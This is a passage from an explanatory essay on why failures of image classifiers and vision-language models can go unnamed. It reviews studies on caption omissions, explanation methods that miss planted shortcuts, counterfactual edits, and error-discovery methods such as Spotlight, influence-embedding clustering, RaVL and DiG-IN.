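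These omissions matter most when the cause of a failure is ordinary. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians who stand on plain grey pavement. Captions rarely mention pavement, whether or not the detector found the pedestrian, so comparing the words in captions of successes and failures would not reveal the cause.

More data doesn't necessarily help. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) used linguistics to predict what caption writers omit and confirmed that public training sets lack this information. Models trained on those captions did poorly on the corresponding kinds of reasoning. The caption writers' instructions affected what they mentioned, so an auditor can recover some of the missing details by asking a captioner about them, but it has to know what to ask.

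### Details without a name

A vision-language model may fail to describe a detail even when its internal features record it. Shahgir and colleagues showed models two pictures. A label in the first marked a point on an object, a shape or a face, and the model had to choose the match from four options in the second. Some of the points were on parts with common names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others were on parts without one, such as the place where the handlebars meet the stem. The researchers also compared the model's internal features for the marked regions directly, without using its written answer. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would score 25%:

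| Accuracy (%) | Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning in words | Internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with a common name | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Parts without one | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities' faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

Squiggles are probably harder to tell apart than stars and circles, since the internal features also do worse on them. But those features still match 86% of squiggles, far more than the model's answers do. Reasoning in words lowers the model's accuracy by 19 points, which Shahgir and colleagues attribute to invented descriptions that mislead it. The results for faces support their argument much less strongly. At best, the written answers score 8.4 points below the internal features for unknown faces and 7.6 points below for celebrities.

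An auditor that asks a model like this what a group of errors has in common may get a fluent but false description. Training can reduce this weakness. Accuracy improved when the researchers taught models arbitrary names for the squiggles, and it improved further when they trained models directly on the matching task, without relying on names.

### Looking for a shortcut that nobody has mentioned

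Many explanation methods show the user something instead of describing it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this avoids the problem, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. In the training pictures of one class, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background. To confirm that a model relied on the planted signal, they added it to pictures that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the planted class. For their normal models, less than 10% switched for every signal and class.

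They tried three kinds of explanation. *Feature attribution* produces a heat map of the pixels that most affect the model's answer. *Concept activation* measures how much the answer depends on a concept the user supplies. *Training-point ranking* lists the training pictures that most influenced the answer.

On hand X-rays that contained the tag, the heat maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 out of 1 for similarity to the correct map, which highlights only the tag. But heat maps for a normal model that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a heat map could easily cause a false alarm. None of the heat-map methods worked reliably for the blur, and concept activation performed poorly even when the researchers tested for blur explicitly.

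An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may have only pictures without it. The researchers compared the heat maps of the normal and shortcut models on such pictures and concluded that the methods would not reveal the shortcut. Their figures are less clear, because three of the four methods did give different maps for the two models on hand X-rays, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But an auditor seldom has a shortcut-free copy of the model to compare with, and no heat map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

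They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
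|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heat maps and concept activation made people a little more doubtful about the shortcut model, but not enough to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected it, and concept activation requires someone to have already thought of the concept. But *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanations differently and argues that some may reveal unknown shortcuts.

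### When the named edit isn't the cause

An audit in words can also mislead when the model responds to something that no named edit captures. *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou et al., 2025) compares the edits that change a classifier's answer with those that people think should change it. In the main test, the classifier decides from a street scene whether a car should stop or move. The program finds a scene with similar objects but the opposite answer, then works out the smallest set of objects to add, remove or replace to turn one scene into the other. An image editor makes these changes one at a time until the classifier's answer changes. Volunteers mark where in the same sequence of pictures they think the answer should change.

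| Audited model | Edits until its answer changed | Edits until people expected a change | Pictures that looked right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.2 | 2.2 | 60% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.4 | 2.3 | 34% |
| EfficientNet | 6.0 | 2.7 | 30% |
| Swin | 6.3 | 2.3 | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.2 | 1.3 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.5 | 1.4 | 80% |

In one scene, a car blocked the road. Removing the car was enough to change the answers of people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DenseNet, an ordinary classifier, changed its answer only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building and left a halo in the picture. If an auditor reported the sixth edit as the cause, an engineer would probably look for the fault in the wrong place.

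Spanos and colleagues take the gap as a sign that ordinary classifiers don't rely on the concepts that people use. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that damage from repeated editing builds up until it changes the classifier's answer. Either way, the objects named in the edits don't fully explain what changed DenseNet's answer. The exact gaps are uncertain because, as they note, their group of volunteers was modest in size.

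### Searching without words

Several methods look for failures without starting from a description. Spotlight, the method that d'Eon and colleagues used on the X-rays, searches the audited model's own last-layer features for a region where its losses are high. Let *x*<sub>i</sub> be the features of image *i* and ℓ<sub>i</sub> the model's loss on it. The program chooses a centre μ and a sharpness τ to solve

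$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\;\frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\quad\text{with}\quad k_i=\max\big(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0\big),\;\;\sum_i k_i\ge S$$

The weight *k* is 1 at the centre and falls with distance. If τ is 0.25, an image at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75, and an image at distance 2 or more has a weight of 0. The minimum total weight *S* stops the program from picking out a few isolated errors, and was 2% of the dataset for images. After finding one region, the program lowers the losses there and searches again.

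Spotlight found groups of faces on which a gender classifier did poorly, including side views, young children and faces in shadow. The dataset had no labels for side views or shadows, so the researchers named those groups by looking at the pictures. They expect Spotlight to have trouble when a model relies on a shortcut. If a bird classifier relies on the background, for example, its features will mostly represent the background and give Spotlight little information for separating the birds.

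Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group errors by their origin in the training data. For a training picture *z′* and a test picture *z*, they estimate how much the loss on *z* would change if the model trained without *z′*:

$$I(z',z)=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and *H* describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Two test pictures belong in the same group if the same training pictures influence them in the same way. The program compresses each test picture's influences into about 100 numbers, then groups the pictures with an ordinary clustering algorithm.

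If the method uses only the model's last layer, the similarity of two pictures reduces to

$$\big[(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\big]\,\big[x\cdot x'\big]$$

where *x* is the picture's features, *y* is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and *p* is the predicted probabilities. Suppose that a model gives a sidewinder snake a probability of 0.2 of being a sidewinder and 0.8 of being a horned viper, so *y* − *p* is (0.8, −0.8). For another sidewinder with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, it is (0.9, −0.9), and the first bracket is 1.44. For a viper that the model mistakes for a sidewinder with a probability of 0.8, the first bracket is −1.28. The two sidewinders tend to end up together and the viper apart, even if all three pictures look alike.

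On ImageNet, one group of errors included both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training pictures that did most to cause these errors all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. A language model listing likely problems with snakes would probably not suggest clock hands.

Wang and colleagues also planted a tag, stripes or a blur in the training X-rays of one age group. In all three tests, the worst slice came from that age group, and about 80% of the training pictures that harmed it most contained the planted signal. This is encouraging for the blur, on which the explanation methods had failed. But because every training picture of that age group contained the signal, the result shows only that the method found the right class, and the user still has to notice the blur.

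A smaller piece of the picture can make the cause easier to see. *RaVL*, by Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), divides each picture into regions and groups similar regions using the audited vision-language model's own vectors. It keeps a group if its regions are often the part of a misclassified picture that best matches the wrong label. It then ranks the groups by how much accuracy differs between pictures with and without such a region, adding up the size of this gap over the classes:

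$$G=w\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}}),\qquad w=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}},n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}$$

If accuracy is 90% on 100 butterfly pictures with flowers and 50% on 300 without, *w* is 0.5 and *G* is 20 points. The weight lowers the score of gaps based on only a few pictures.

In 654 tests with planted shortcuts, RaVL's average precision at 10 was 62%. Varma and colleagues report this as a 191% improvement over the closest baseline, which was a random ordering that scored 21%. The methods adapted from whole-image searches did no better than chance. RaVL also received the true outlines of the objects, which an auditor would usually have to estimate. Using RaVL on existing models, Varma and colleagues found that CLIP recognised fast-food restaurants 48 percentage points more often when a shop sign was visible. A medical version of CLIP recognised enlarged hearts 15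 percentage points more often when the X-ray showed metal clips from clothing. A crop of a metal clip is easy to interpret, but a blur or an arrangement of several objects may not fit in one region.

These three methods need test pictures that already contain the failure. *DiG-IN*, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), generates pictures on which two classifiers, *f* and *g*, disagree about a class *y*:

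$$\max_x\; p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$$

Stable Diffusion starts from a plain prompt that names the class. The program then adjusts the starting noise and the numbers that represent the text, so the final picture doesn't have to match any sentence. The program needs gradients from both classifiers, and it can't find errors that they share or errors on pictures that Stable Diffusion can't produce.

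Augustin and colleagues used it to compare CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. CLIP labelled waffles "waffle iron", spoons on wooden tables "wooden spoon" and stone bridges "steel arch bridge". It also made the bridge error on 14% of ImageNet's test photographs of viaducts. To check the generated failures against real photographs, the researchers searched a web collection with queries such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table". This check worked only for failures that someone could describe, even though the search for failures didn't depend on words.

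### What a missing name costs

An engineer can't type an unnamed failure into a search engine, ask a photographer for more examples of it or warn users about it. People often describe the same slice differently even when looking at its images, so a colleague may not understand which failure a report refers to.

Example pictures can partly replace a name for a failure. AdaVision can search for pictures that resemble earlier failures, and a radiologist can look at a group of pictures that an engineer can't interpret. A model can sometimes be retrained without naming the failure, too. Varma and colleagues used RaVL's groups of regions to train models to ignore the planted features. In tests where RaVL had found the right feature fairly well, accuracy on the worst group of pictures rose from 31.4% with ordinary training to 39.1%. But repeating examples from underrepresented groups gave 37.8%,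 so most of that gain didn't depend on the special training.

### Why benchmarks understate the problem

Most benchmarks can't measure how many failures go unnamed, because their designers had to name the failures first. The benchmark that accompanies *GH-ESD*, for example, counts only errors in slices that experts defined in words. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 errors and the experts' definitions cover 400. A method that finds every defined slice gets a perfect score while accounting for only 40% of the errors, and it would get no credit for finding a real failure among the other 600. Some of the 600 may be isolated mistakes, but the benchmark can't show how many.

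Planted shortcuts have the same limitation when they come from a list of colours, objects or settings. Planting a blur, a compression level or a squiggle would test more of what language misses. The X-ray experiments with blur do a little of this.

None of the studies discussed here appears to measure what share of a model's errors its named slices account for. The closest figure comes from Wang and colleagues' ImageNet test, which used unnamed groups. Their classifier was 69% accurate on 5,000 pictures, so it made about 1,550 errors. The method found 25 groups with at least 25 pictures each and an accuracy of 40% or less. Together they held 954 pictures and about 620, or 40%, of the errors. But the classifier also got about 23% of the remaining pictures wrong, and at that rate it would have made about 220 errors on the 954 regardless of what each group had in common. That leaves about 400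 extra errors, or 26% of the total. Counting smaller groups and milder failures could raise this figure, but it is probably too high for these 25 groups, because the method chose them for their errors and nobody retested them on new pictures.
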